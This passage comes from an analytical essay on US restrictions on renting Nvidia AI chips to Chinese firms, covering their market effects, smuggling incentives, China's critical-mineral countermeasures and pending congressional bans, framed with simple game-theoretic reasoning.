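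The bureau also threatened import restrictions and tighter limits on chip purchases for countries that tolerate evasion. In the supplier game, this penalty persuades a reluctant state to cooperate. Even if Singapore or Malaysia has little to fear from Chinese AI, a shortage of chips for its own data centres could hurt it badly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, McGuire calls this unprecedented and infers that Commerce resisted until the White House forced it to publish. If he is right, a reluctant department now has to enforce the rule. In the inspection game, halving the harm that the inspector attributes to smuggling doubles the amount it tolerates.

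### Early effects

Companies reacted more strongly than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers that refuse to supply cloud companies if any of the computing power will go to Chinese customers. Before the rule, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), Nvidia had asked its partners only to keep most of their business non-Chinese. Nvidia has also reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

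Such caution makes sense for a seller that faces a large penalty and cannot tell which customers will break the rules. It makes denial more effective than the text of the rules alone would, but it also blocks lawful business, including small rentals below the threshold and data centres with no Chinese customers. These losses come on top of the sales to China that the leader's companies forgo.

Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for resale and that the price of renting one fell by about 7 percent in a month. If cancelled Chinese orders explain the fall, the chips are becoming cheaper outside China as they become scarcer inside it. In early November, before the rule, a rack of B300s already cost $2.8 million on the black market. A wider price gap makes smuggling more profitable, so some of the demand for rented chips will probably shift to smuggled ones, and inspectors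 will have to check more shipments to keep smuggling at its old level.

The price gap is also a useful measure of how well denial works. If smugglers could move chips freely, a rack would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in Singapore. A lasting premium means the controls impose a cost on buyers, even if many chips get through.

### China's counter-measures

On 17 November, the day after news of the rule broke, China's commerce ministry threatened counter-measures if the United States persisted (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). It is coercion towards Malaysia or Brazil, which can avoid penalties by policing their data centres, but towards China it is denial, since Beijing can make no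 specific concession that would lift it. China's threat carried more weight because the US and Chinese presidents were about to meet (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

China's strongest countermeasure is its control of critical minerals. The country supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports in response to American controls. Washington reportedly lifted its 2025 ban on the H20 chip, and a similar ban on chip-design software, in exchange for easier access to minerals. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that such bargains defeat the purpose of controls meant to weaken a rival's military.

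Suppose denying chips to China is worth 10 a year to the leader, but losing China's minerals would do it 15 a year of harm. If the leader believes that China will withhold minerals for as long as the denial lasts, it does better to sell the chips. If new mines and stockpiles reduce the harm to 8, it does better to withhold the chips and accept the shortage. A credible policy of denial therefore depends partly on spending on mines and stockpiles. Cutting supplies weakens China's leverage over time, because users of a restricted mineral learn to need less of it, as they did with rare earths after 2010. China keeps its leverage longer if it threatens to cut supplies than if it cuts them.

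Beijing can also threaten to withhold rare earths from America's partners. It has warned South Korea that it will lose access to Chinese rare earths if it sends American military contractors equipment containing them. This copies the American practice of controlling what foreign companies do with American technology. Each supplier state then has to weigh one power's penalty for selling against the other's penalty for refusing to sell. As Washington asks more of its partners, it has to outweigh more of these threats.

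China has also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips, as it did with the H20 in 2025. If Chinese companies will not buy, offering to sell brings the leader no revenue and does not keep them dependent on its chips, so the leader loses less by denying them. China's policy also weakens the argument that denial gives Huawei a protected market, because Beijing can create one itself.

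But Chinese buyers have not rejected American chips altogether, since some still pay black-market prices for B300s. This makes it difficult for the leader to keep China dependent by selling it chips. Chips weak enough to sell safely may find few buyers, while the chips Chinese companies want would reduce the leader's advantage.

Congress may soon take part of that choice away from the president. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, from China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. A president could not easily trade away a ban written into law, so Chinese companies deciding whether to wait for American chips would find denial more credible. Washington would also lose a concession it could offer in exchange for minerals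 or a pause in AI development. The ban on ASML's machines would test the coalition more severely, because the Netherlands would have to give up sales of a product that China still buys in large quantities.
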